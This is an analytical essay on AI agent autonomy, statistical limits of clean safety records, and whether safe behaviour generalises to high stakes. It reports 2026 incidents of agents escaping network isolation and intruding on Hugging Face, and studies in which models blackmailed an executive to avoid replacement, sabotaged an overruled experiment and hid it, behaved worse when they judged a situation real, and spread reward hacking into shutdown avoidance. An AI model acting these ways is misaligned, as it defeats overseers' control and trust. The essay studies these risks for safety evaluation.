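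The claim that risk rises with autonomy is most convincing when everything else stays the same, but in practice other things change too. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, routine system monitoring was rated high for autonomy but very low for risk, because little could go wrong. Replacing a tired human approver with a better automatic check makes an agent more autonomous but may reduce the harm it does, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests. Decisions about an agent's permissions should therefore take into account the stakes and the quality of the checks as well as the level of autonomy.

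The paper also defines full autonomy inconsistently. Under the table's definition, Claude Code would count as fully autonomous even when it asks its user before every command, because it writes and runs new code. The text adds that the code must go beyond constraints set in advance, so a coding agent in a secure container would not be fully autonomous. This narrower definition makes the paper's conclusion easier to accept, but whether the conclusion applies to a coding agent then depends on whether its container is secure.

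Some people want fully autonomous systems because they might shed light on human intelligence or help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even a very capable general system should leave people some control. That seems right wherever a single error could be catastrophic. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but a much weaker reason to require a person's approval for low-stakes actions, such as an agent testing a discount code.

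### When the system obeys

Control by some people can be dangerous for everyone else, though all three arguments treat human control as something to protect. A ruler who wants to hold power illegally needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. If obedient AI systems could do their work, a few people could act without the consent of the many they used to need. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the most brutal regimes of the past relied on people, which gave those people some influence and limited how far the regimes could neglect them.

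Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of very capable AI is the power it would confer, whether or not a system escapes control. He thinks that many people find a rogue system implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. He also warns that alignment research can speed up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Even if AI systems are obedient, people could lose control, since someone could tell a system to undermine human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions malice and a belief that AI should be freer as possible motives for doing this.

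A system could instead refuse some orders, but then it would be acting on its own judgement, which might be wrong. Designers can balance the two dangers more easily if they separate refusing to act from resisting correction. An agent could decline to delete a political opponent's records and still let its operators switch it off. This protects people only partly, because whoever controls the system's training could train it to stop refusing. Preventing that takes ordinary divisions of power, such as requiring several people from different organisations to approve a change to a powerful model.

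Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers might help contain a rogue system but would concentrate power. Spreading it widely makes abuse by a single group harder but also gives more people the chance to release something they can't control. How people weigh these dangers depends largely on which of the arguments above they find most convincing.

### The incidents of 2026

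In 2026, AI agents went beyond their instructions in ways that affected real organisations. During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models got around the controls isolating them from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents from Anthropic, Google and Meta also reached real organisations' systems without authorisation that year.

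On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the Hugging Face case (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI says that an internal research model was mainly responsible, that the models were working with reduced safeguards, and that their actions conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks.

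This is strong evidence that agents can exceed their instructions outside laboratory experiments on misbehaviour. It also supports part of the capability premise, because the agents got past real barriers and reached another company's systems. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that current systems could not robustly combine the relevant capabilities in real environments. After July, that judgement looks too confident, at least for agents skilled in cybersecurity.

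The incident provides much less support for the premise that AI systems will have lasting aims of their own. The models were taking a test of their hacking ability, so breaking into systems was close to what OpenAI had asked them to do, though they did it in the wrong place. An agent that goes beyond its task can cause serious damage without having aims that outlast it.

The incident also did not amount to a lasting loss of control. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and suspected an AI agent before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI could still investigate and restrict its models, and it paused some training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Regaining control was disruptive but not catastrophic. Breaking into a server also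 doesn't show that an agent could stay there once people were looking for it.

Some people think that talk of "rogue" AI excuses OpenAI. The National (2026) quotes a widely shared LinkedIn post complaining that the press was discussing the models' behaviour instead of the company's. The complaint has merit, because OpenAI chose to run powerful models with reduced safeguards and was responsible for the barriers. But control is still a problem, because if one of the best-funded AI companies couldn't contain its agents during a planned test, other firms may not manage it either. The incident is therefore evidence against the more optimistic version of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, in which firms keep control mainly because failures are bad for business.

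Events gave more support to their warning that restricting AI models could deprive defenders of useful tools. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use leading OpenAI or Anthropic models against the attack and had to use Chinese ones, because the American government had made the companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities.

The incidents offer little evidence about gradual disempowerment, in which people give up control willingly over many years. They give some support to the case against full autonomy by showing that the barriers around an agent can fail. They can't show that risk rises with each degree of autonomy, because nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks with less freedom. Calculating a rate of incidents would also require knowing how many comparable runs ended safely.

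### What would change the assessment

Each argument leads to different expectations, so further evidence could make it more or less plausible.

| Argument | Evidence that would strengthen it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system resists correction | Agents resist shutdown during ordinary work, or their copies survive a serious attempt to remove them | Much more capable agents keep accepting correction, including when they can't tell that they are in a test |
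| Many delegations become irreversible | Organisations try to take work back from AI and fail because they lack the staff or can't survive the cost | Organisations regularly take work back after failures and stay competitive |
| Risk rises with each degree of autonomy | The same agent does more harm on the same tasks at every step up, even with good automatic checks | Harm stays level or falls when good automatic checks replace human approval |

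Researchers could test the effect of autonomy now by giving one agent the same tasks in a closed environment under several sets of permissions. Evidence about whether agents resist correction is harder to interpret, because leading models can sometimes tell when researchers are testing them. An agent that accepts shutdown in a test might therefore behave differently in use.

Evidence of gradual disempowerment may come too late to help. Workers' share of national income could stay near 60% for years while companies stop training people for the jobs they expect AI to do. An organisation could look for earlier signs by occasionally running an important function without AI for a day. If a web shop's staff can't process orders that day, the owner discovers the problem while she can still rebuild their ability to do the work.

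## What a clean record in low-stakes work can prove

People often give an agent more autonomy because it hasn't failed so far. Suppose the web-shop agent has worked for a year without a serious mistake, mostly on a test copy of the shop, and its owner is considering letting it change the live order database without asking. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the agent fails. A year without failures only sets an upper limit on that rate, and the limit can be much higher than the size of the record suggests.

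### The rule of three

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each action, and the actions are independent, the chance that it completes *n* actions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

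p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications, and applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

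The bound is the highest failure rate that fits the record reasonably well. It is not an estimate of the actual rate, which may be far lower or even zero. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced with 4.6.

Suppose an agent has carried out a million actions without a failure. The bound is 3 in a million. But if only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, the share that Anthropic found among its customers' tool calls, the record contains just 8,000 irreversible actions. The bound for those is 3/8,000, or 3.75 in 10,000, which is 125 times as high. The other 992,000 actions help lower that bound only if the agent's mistakes on reversible and irreversible actions are related in some known way.

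The difference greatly affects what the owner should allow. If a task gains 1 when it succeeds, a failure rate of 3 in a million would justify letting the system act without review when a failure would lose up to about 333,000. At a rate of 3.75 in 10,000, the limit is about 2,700.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

In the best-known use of this reasoning in AI, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so the cars would need about 3/0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

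That is the best case, because a single death raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate precisely, or showing that it is somewhat better than the human rate, takes far longer:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
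| The rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The test in the last row also has a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show, before the cars were released, that they were safe enough. They recommended adding simulations, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence arrives.

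Ten years later, the evidence is much better. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

The distance is almost the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but it can't settle their question about deaths, because Waymo's figure counts deaths together with serious injuries. Comparing the rate of serious crashes with that of human drivers is easier. Waymo's earlier figures, up to March 2026, give a human benchmark of 0.23 serious crashes per million miles. At that rate, 13 million miles without a serious crash would have been enough to show that the cars were no worse. Waymo's cars had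 about three in 220 million miles, where the benchmark predicts about 50. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

Waymo did the analysis itself, though it uses published methods and crash reports that outsiders can check. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the cities had no significant snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The result is strong evidence about driving under those conditions but weaker evidence about driving on snowy rural roads.

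The cars' record is evidence about driving when people could be hurt because they carried passengers on public roads. A million miles around an empty car park would have shown much less. But passengers and other road users bore the risk while the evidence accumulated. An owner who lets an agent work only on a test copy of a database avoids that kind of risk, but learns less about how the agent would handle the live database because it never works there.

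### Very high reliability

Some systems have to be far safer than a car. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement that aircraft equipment have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t₀* hours without failing. The observer's probability that it will run for another *t* hours is then

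t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it fails within the next 1,000. An observer would need to have seen a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years, to give the program an even chance of running a billion more.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Better statistical methods can't help much, because they don't supply the missing evidence.

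*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that the limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect. It rejects the common reading of the 1993 paper, that the limit is fixed. Fast computers now make very long simulated tests possible, but it then becomes more important to know whether the tests would detect a failure. A developer could easily run an agent through ten million simulated repairs, but the result would be worth little if the scoring program accepted bad ones.

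### Where the assumptions fail for AI agents

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, that the system and its mix of work stay the same, and that someone notices every failure. AI agents can violate all of these assumptions, usually in ways that make a clean record look like stronger evidence than it is.

Copies of an agent share their faults, so their actions are not independent. Suppose the 8,000 irreversible actions were 50 kinds of situation, such as refunding a cancelled order, repeated 160 times each. If the agent did the same thing every time a situation came up, the record would contain only 50 independent trials, and the bound would be about 6% instead of 0.0375%. Language models vary their answers, so the right bound is probably somewhere between the two. A fault may also need a trigger that has not yet occurred. If the agent mishandles orders placed on 29 February,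 three years of clean records from a thousand shops may contain no trial of that fault.

Using several different agents helps less than one might hope. In experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same job, combining the programs was more reliable than using a single one, but much less reliable than it would have been if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail too.

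A new model version may reset the count. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model about every five hours. If its users' agents took 8,000 irreversible actions a month, each version would handle about 55 of them, so a clean record would bound its failure rate at about 5%. Starting from zero each time is too strict if little has changed, but nobody has a good measure of how much of the old record still applies. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can add a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. Changes to an agent's instructions, tools or permissions raise the same problem.

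A developer's success with earlier versions gives some reassurance. If all *n* systems produced by a development method have been safe, and the observer knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one is also safe at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight safe versions in a row, the ninth would still have a one-in-ten chance of being unsafe. They consider even this optimistic, since it assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones.

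Failures can also go unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, advises readers of a study with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If people notice only a share *d* of an agent's failures, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(d · n)

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the shop's owner noticed failures at that rate, her 8,000 clean trials would support an upper bound no better than about 2.8 failures per 1,000 trials. The record would give her no protection against a kind of failure she never notices, such as a security flaw that a thief uses quietly.

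Finally, the work changes as agents spread beyond software. If 1% of the 8,000 irreversible actions were payments, the agent has made 80 payments, and the upper bound on its failure rate for payments is nearly 4%. If payments then grew to half of its irreversible actions, its overall failure rate could be nearly 2%, about fifty times the old bound, even though the agent had not changed.

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies widely by type of crash. Compared with the human benchmark, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The overall advantage would be smaller in a service where rear-end crashes were more common. An AI agent might also behave differently because it recognises that the stakes have changed, which is mostly not a concern with cars.

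### What low-stakes records do show

A low-stakes record is much more useful for measuring common errors than for ruling out rare ones. Estimating a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, by the formula Kalra and Paddock use. An agent that makes a mistake once in 100 actions would make 96 mistakes in 9,600 actions, which a busy shop could collect on a test copy of its system without risking real orders.

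Low-stakes work can also quickly disprove a claim of safety. Suppose a vendor says that its agent deletes the wrong file at most once in a million actions. If the agent deletes a wrong file within its first 1,000 actions, either the claim is false or something with at most a 0.1% chance of happening has happened. Supporting the same claim would take three million clean actions.

The record also shows how the agent fails. If it once deleted the test database because two folders had similar names, the owner can rename the folders and take away its permission to delete before it handles real orders, even if she doesn't know its exact failure rate.

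An AI agent's record should include near misses as well as damage. If an automatic check stops a shop's agent from deleting live orders, the shop is unharmed, but the agent still tried to delete them. An owner who counts only damage is measuring the agent and the check together, so she will expect too little damage if she later removes the check. The actions that Anthropic's internal monitor blocks could be useful evidence of near misses, although some of them may be harmless.

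Serious failures can be calculated from minor ones only if the ratio between them stays the same. For example, if one wrong deletion in 50 would destroy something valuable, an owner could count wrong deletions and divide by 50. But the ratio can change. In Waymo's human benchmark, about one injury crash in 17 involves a serious injury or death. Applying that ratio to the roughly 156 injury crashes of Waymo's cars predicts nine serious ones, three times as many as they had. In this case the calculation overestimates the danger, but it would underestimate the danger from an AI agent that made few small mistakes and a larger proportion of disastrous ones.

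### Evidence from outside the record

People usually know something about a system before they test it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much this knowledge can change the estimated risk. In its example, a new dye for medical scans has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions. But the old dye caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a doctor might expect about the same rate from the new one and be 95% sure that it is below 0.75%. Combining that belief with the 167 clean cases lowers the bound to 0.11%.

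Most of that improvement comes from the belief that the new dye resembles the old one. An owner would be making a similar assumption if she trusted a new model because its predecessor was safe. In a simple version of the calculation, prior knowledge counts as *b* extra clean trials:

p ≈ 3/(n + b)

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean trials. The owner has only 8,000, so she needs prior knowledge equivalent to another 292,000, and about 97% of the evidence would come from something other than the agent's record. That may be reasonable if she can say where the knowledge comes from.

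Assuming the worst can also lead to too little caution. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when calculated with the rule of three's upper bound for the false-alarm rate, but 5.3% with the average rate that Winkler and colleagues considered most reasonable. Someone who applied the upper bound to a monitor that had never raised a false alarm would likewise take its first warning about an agent too lightly.

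Evidence about a system's inner workings can reduce the number of trials further. If inspectors think there is a probability *q* that a program has no fault of a certain kind, and that a faulty one would fail at rate *p*, then after *n* clean trials the probability that it has no such fault is

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ)

Suppose *q* is one half. If a faulty program would fail once in 1,000 actions, 8,000 clean actions raise the probability that the program is sound to 99.97%. If it would fail only once in 100,000, the same record raises that probability to just 52%, so for rare faults nearly all the confidence has to come from the inspection.

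Inspectors can work out well from its code how a short program will behave if it only checks whether a payment is under £100. They can't yet do this for the general behaviour of a large language model, because nobody can work out everything it will do from its weights. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a mathematical proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

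They suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they also had to rely on separate safety mechanisms. The shop's owner could put a small, well-tested program between the agent and the live database. If the program let through one harmful command in 1,000, and its failures were unrelated to the agent's, the bound of 3.75 in 10,000 would fall to about 4 in 10 million. That calculation fails if the agent can find a way around the program, as OpenAI's agents did with their network controls in July 2026.

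## Whether safe behaviour carries over when the stakes rise

The owner can use the agent's failure rate on a test copy of the web shop to predict its failure rate in the live shop only if the agent behaves the same way in both. It might not, because the live shop will present situations that never came up in the copy and allow actions the copy didn't, such as sending real money. The agent may also be able to tell when it is working in the copy.

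### Errors that retraining can repair

Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, explains why low-stakes work is easier to make safe. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than its developer needs to collect new data and retrain it. Safety therefore depends both on each error doing little harm and on someone continuing to correct the system before the errors add up.

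Suppose the shop starts selling abroad and its agent gets the tax wrong on discounted orders. The owner refunds a few customers, the developer adds the corrected orders to the training data, and the next version gets the tax right. Nobody had to foresee the problem. Christiano argues that developers in this position hardly need to worry about distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it is used in, because the system keeps training on new situations as they arise.

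He also sets a target for the total cost of this learning. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can gain or lose, *k* the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, and *T* the number it makes in all. Compared with a system that always does what people want, the total loss should be at most roughly

ρ · k · √T

Suppose a bad decision costs the shop at most 10 and the agent makes 50 decisions between updates. Ignoring constant factors, the limit is 50,000 after 10,000 decisions, or 5 per decision. After a million decisions it is 500,000, or 0.5 per decision. But if one command can destroy a business worth a million, the limit exceeds the value of the business from the first decision, so it provides no useful guarantee. Slow updates raise the limit just as expensive errors do. If a thousand shops use the same agent, it makes a thousand times as many decisions before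 the developer can correct it.

The argument assumes that the developer can score every decision correctly. The underlying proof covers only learning problems simpler than training a neural network, although Christiano gives informal reasons to expect a similar result there. The argument also requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources. Christiano warns that even then, things could go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

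An error can be final for one party but not for another. If the agent deletes the only copy of a shop's orders, the shop may close, but the developer can still study the failure and retrain the agent for everyone else. The hardest case is an error after which nobody can retrain anything.

### A step that nobody can rehearse

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith distinguishes safe inputs, where developers can let a system fail and learn from the failure, from dangerous inputs, where the system has a real chance of causing a loss of control if it tries. Developers have to train and test on safe inputs and rely on good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones, because testing on dangerous inputs would itself risk a loss of control. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". Success the first time is some evidence that the method works, but each new kind of dangerous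 situation is another first attempt.

Inferring how a system will behave at high stakes from how it behaves at low stakes isn't always hard. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, though the friend has never had one. A system also doesn't need to be safe in every imaginable situation, only in the dangerous ones it actually meets. Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, adds that an AI system could have quite alien motives and still reliably refuse dangerous options.

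He illustrates the easy kind of step with American football fans. In his example, an agent could do almost any task better by pressing a button that gives it more computing power. Its developer trains it not to press the button, but never lets it meet a Miami Dolphins fan during training. The agent probably still won't press the button when it meets one. The developer can check this reasoning by also holding back fans of several other teams during training and seeing how the agent behaves when it first meets them.

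Moving to dangerous inputs may be a bigger change than any the developer can practise, because safe tests necessarily leave out the new options that make the situation dangerous. Carlsmith therefore advises developers not to make a system more capable at the same time as they expose it to dangerous options. Doing both is like giving an apparently kind person an intelligence-enhancing drug and then the chance to steal, instead of only the chance to steal. For the web shop, this means the owner shouldn't switch to a new model on the day she gives the agent access to the live database.

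### Unfamiliar situations

An agent may be able to do a new task but not do it safely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that this is partly due to the nature of safety and not only to poor training. A small change in a task may require only a small change in how the agent completes it, but a large change in how the agent completes it safely. If the owner asks the agent to record a customer's phone number as well as their name, the agent has one more box to fill in. To do this safely, it may also need to check the number, warn the owner if it looks wrong, and tell the owner that it is about to save personal data.

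They prove a version of this claim for a simple mathematical system that a controller steers by responding to its current state. A task *Q* specifies which states are costly, and *K(Q)* is the best rule for steering. The proof concerns how sharply the best rule can change from one task to another, measured by the largest possible value of

size of the change in K(Q) / size of the change in Q

This maximum is called the Lipschitz constant. When it is high, two similar tasks can require very different responses, so learning one gives less information about the other. The ordinary controller is designed for the best average result, while the safe one is designed for the worst disturbances within a set limit. Under certain conditions, the safe controller's constant is at least *c* times the ordinary controller's, where *c* depends on the system.

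In some systems *c* is very large, but in others it is below 1, and for those the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder to carry over. In simulations, the estimated constant was consistently higher for the safe controller, even when the theorem's conditions didn't hold. The claim that a higher constant leads to worse performance on new tasks relies on earlier research and on the experiments.

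Slutzky and colleagues trained some "students" to copy a teacher that behaved safely and others to copy one that ignored safety. In one experiment, a simulated drone flew to 30 target positions in training and 10 new ones in testing. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden blocks, and another coped with a force of up to a fifth of the drone's weight. In an office experiment, a small Llama model learned to create and update customer records by copying GPT-5.2. There were 24 kinds of task for training and 6 for testing. The safe teacher followed seven rules, including warning the user before entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits.

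| Experiment | Teacher | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mathematical system | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Simple mathematical system | Ignores safety | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Drone | Avoids forbidden blocks | 0.61 | 145 |
| Drone | Copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Drone | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |

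Results can be compared only within an experiment, because the scales differ between experiments. In the office experiment, the two students had almost the same error rate on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the rate rose by about 9 percentage points for the safe teacher's student and by about 1 point for the other student. An owner who judged that other student only by how well it handled new tasks would have seen little wrong.

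These errors measure how far a student departed from its teacher, not how often it did harm. In the office experiment, any action that didn't match the teacher's exactly counted as an error, so a sensible warning in different words would have counted too. The student was also a very small model that had to work out the safety rules from examples, whereas a shop owner can write her rules into the agent's instructions. The study covers only learning by imitation. It is good evidence that skill at new tasks doesn't guarantee safety at them, but it doesn't show how large the gap between skill and safety would be in a leading model. It also didn't test higher stakes, because the new tasks were no more dangerous than the old ones.

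Results from one safety test may not carry over even to another test. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Risky-Bench* that models which seemed safe when given openly malicious requests often failed when someone planted harmful instructions in everyday tasks such as ordering food.

An agent may also fail to notice that the stakes have risen. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 worked for the founder of a company that was closing down. It sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, drafted a reply that left out a suspicious payment to the founder, and removed that payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the board had approved the payment. In another run, the model recognised the problem at the start and refused to send the figure,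 so it was evidently able to detect the danger but didn't always do so when the requests arrived one at a time.

### Options that did not exist before

A test copy of a shop contains no customer secrets, so it can't show whether an agent would misuse them. Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* gave 16 models access to the emails of fictional companies and let them send messages without approval. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Such models normally refuse harmful requests, and they behaved well in a control condition where nobody threatened them and the company's aims matched their own.

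Anthropic designed the scenarios so that blackmail seemed to be the model's only way to reach its goal, and it notes that models tended to choose ethical options when they had them. At the time, it knew of no such blackmail in real use. The models tested are also old, and Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test.

The problem persists in newer models, in other forms. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, an agent at an AI laboratory had objected to an experiment and the project's leader had overruled it, but the agent still had enough access to interfere. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once. The ten other models never hid one in 200 runs combined, but several changed or stopped the work without permission and then told the team, in up to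 13 of 20 runs each.

People can correct an agent that openly stops an experiment far more easily than one that reports a false success. But both have made a decision that people had reserved for themselves, and neither would have shown this tendency in routine work it had no reason to object to. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted those scenarios to particular models, so the rates they report don't predict how often this happens in practice or which model is safest. Neither study ran the same conflict at low and high stakes, so neither can show how much the stakes themselves matter.

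### Telling a test from real use

Models sometimes behave better when they know someone is checking. In a further experiment in the 2025 study, Anthropic asked Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. Claude misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real. Zvi reports in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test.

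If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the rate of bad conduct that testers observe is a mixture. With *a* as the share of tests the model recognises,

observed rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

If we take the figures for Opus 4 at face value, a tester whose scenarios fooled the model only one time in ten would see blackmail in about 11% of runs, while the rate in situations the model believed were real would be 55%. Running more of the same tests would make the 11% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 55%.

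The figures don't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, since a model already inclined to behave badly might be more likely to call the situation real. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, and OpenAI addressed this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) by varying how aware models were of being evaluated. Raising that awareness reduced covert misbehaviour, and lowering it had the opposite effect. They also warned that awareness of evaluation was increasing. Both results come from models that companies have since replaced.

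In the closest successor study, from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the laboratory scenario might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so it didn't behave better when it voiced suspicion, though 20 runs are too few to establish a pattern either way. Models from companies other than Google mentioned a possible test in no more than 2 of 20 runs. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

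Developers can make tests more realistic. Anthropic said on its *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026 that it had done so with a new version of its testing tool, Petri. Carlsmith doubts that more realistic tests will be enough for systems more capable than their testers. He thinks the hardest part of the problem is ruling out a system that behaves well on safe inputs in order to gain access to dangerous ones, because it would look just like a safe system in tests. Examining a model's internal workings might help, but he fears that this could miss serious cases.

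An agent can behave differently in a test without having such a plan. It may have learned that instructions in artificial-looking exercises mean something different from instructions at work. Either way, the owner can't assume that the agent will behave in the live shop as it did in the test. She could check by giving it identical harmless jobs on the test copy and on the live shop and comparing how often it attempts something it shouldn't. A difference would be a warning, but finding none at low stakes wouldn't establish what the agent does at high stakes.

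### Whether cheating spreads, and whether honesty does

Bad conduct can carry over quite well, even though good conduct sometimes fails to. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), researchers trained models on more than a thousand examples of reward hacking in small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then cheated in new settings. One of them, GPT-4.1, also did worse things that were unrelated to the examples, including trying to avoid being shut down.

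Those models learned from examples that people had written to teach cheating. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) studied a setting closer to ordinary development. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic actually used. The model learned to cheat on the tasks and also began to feign good intentions, cooperate with malicious people and attempt sabotage.

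Two further results from that study bear on whether low-stakes behaviour predicts high-stakes behaviour. After ordinary safety training with chat-style questions, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so someone who tested it only in chat would have thought the problem was solved. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but no longer picked up the worse conduct. The worse conduct apparently came from something the model had learned about breaking rules, rather than from the cheating itself.

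This makes small dishonesty in low-stakes work more worrying than the immediate harm suggests. If the shop's agent writes code that only passes the test, the damage may be trivial, but the same training could have affected how it treats its instructions elsewhere. Carlsmith cautions that nobody knows which flaws in training lead to which kinds of dangerous behaviour. A system that cheats on tasks, or even lies, won't necessarily try to seize power when it can. Both 2025 experiments were designed to test whether bad behaviour could spread in this way, and neither shows how common this is among released models.

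Whether good conduct spreads as readily seems to depend on how developers teach it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) compares two kinds of training material. One resembled the blackmail test, with the AI system itself in a dilemma. In the other, a *user* asked for advice about an ethically unclear situation in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) of the advice material improved the test results as much as training on 28 times as much material that resembled the test. The advice material also led to better results on a broader assessment of conduct.

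Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on made-up dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A perfect score can therefore mean either that a model has learned to be honest or that it has learned what this kind of test looks like. Only tests unlike the model's training can distinguish between the two, so a test can no longer do this once developers train on it.

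The evidence is encouraging but limited. A model that learned by advising other people acted better itself, which shows good conduct spreading to a different kind of situation, but Anthropic measured this on its own models, in simulations. Even if good conduct spreads as well as bad conduct, people have less reason to rely on it, because it has to carry over to every dangerous situation the agent meets, and bad conduct in just one of them could cause a disaster.

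### A shop with little to lose

Anthropic tried something close to the web-shop example in Project Vend, first described in June 2025, when it let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. It sold some goods below cost, gave discounts to staff who talked it into them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The shop lost money, but not much, and Anthropic could correct all of these mistakes.

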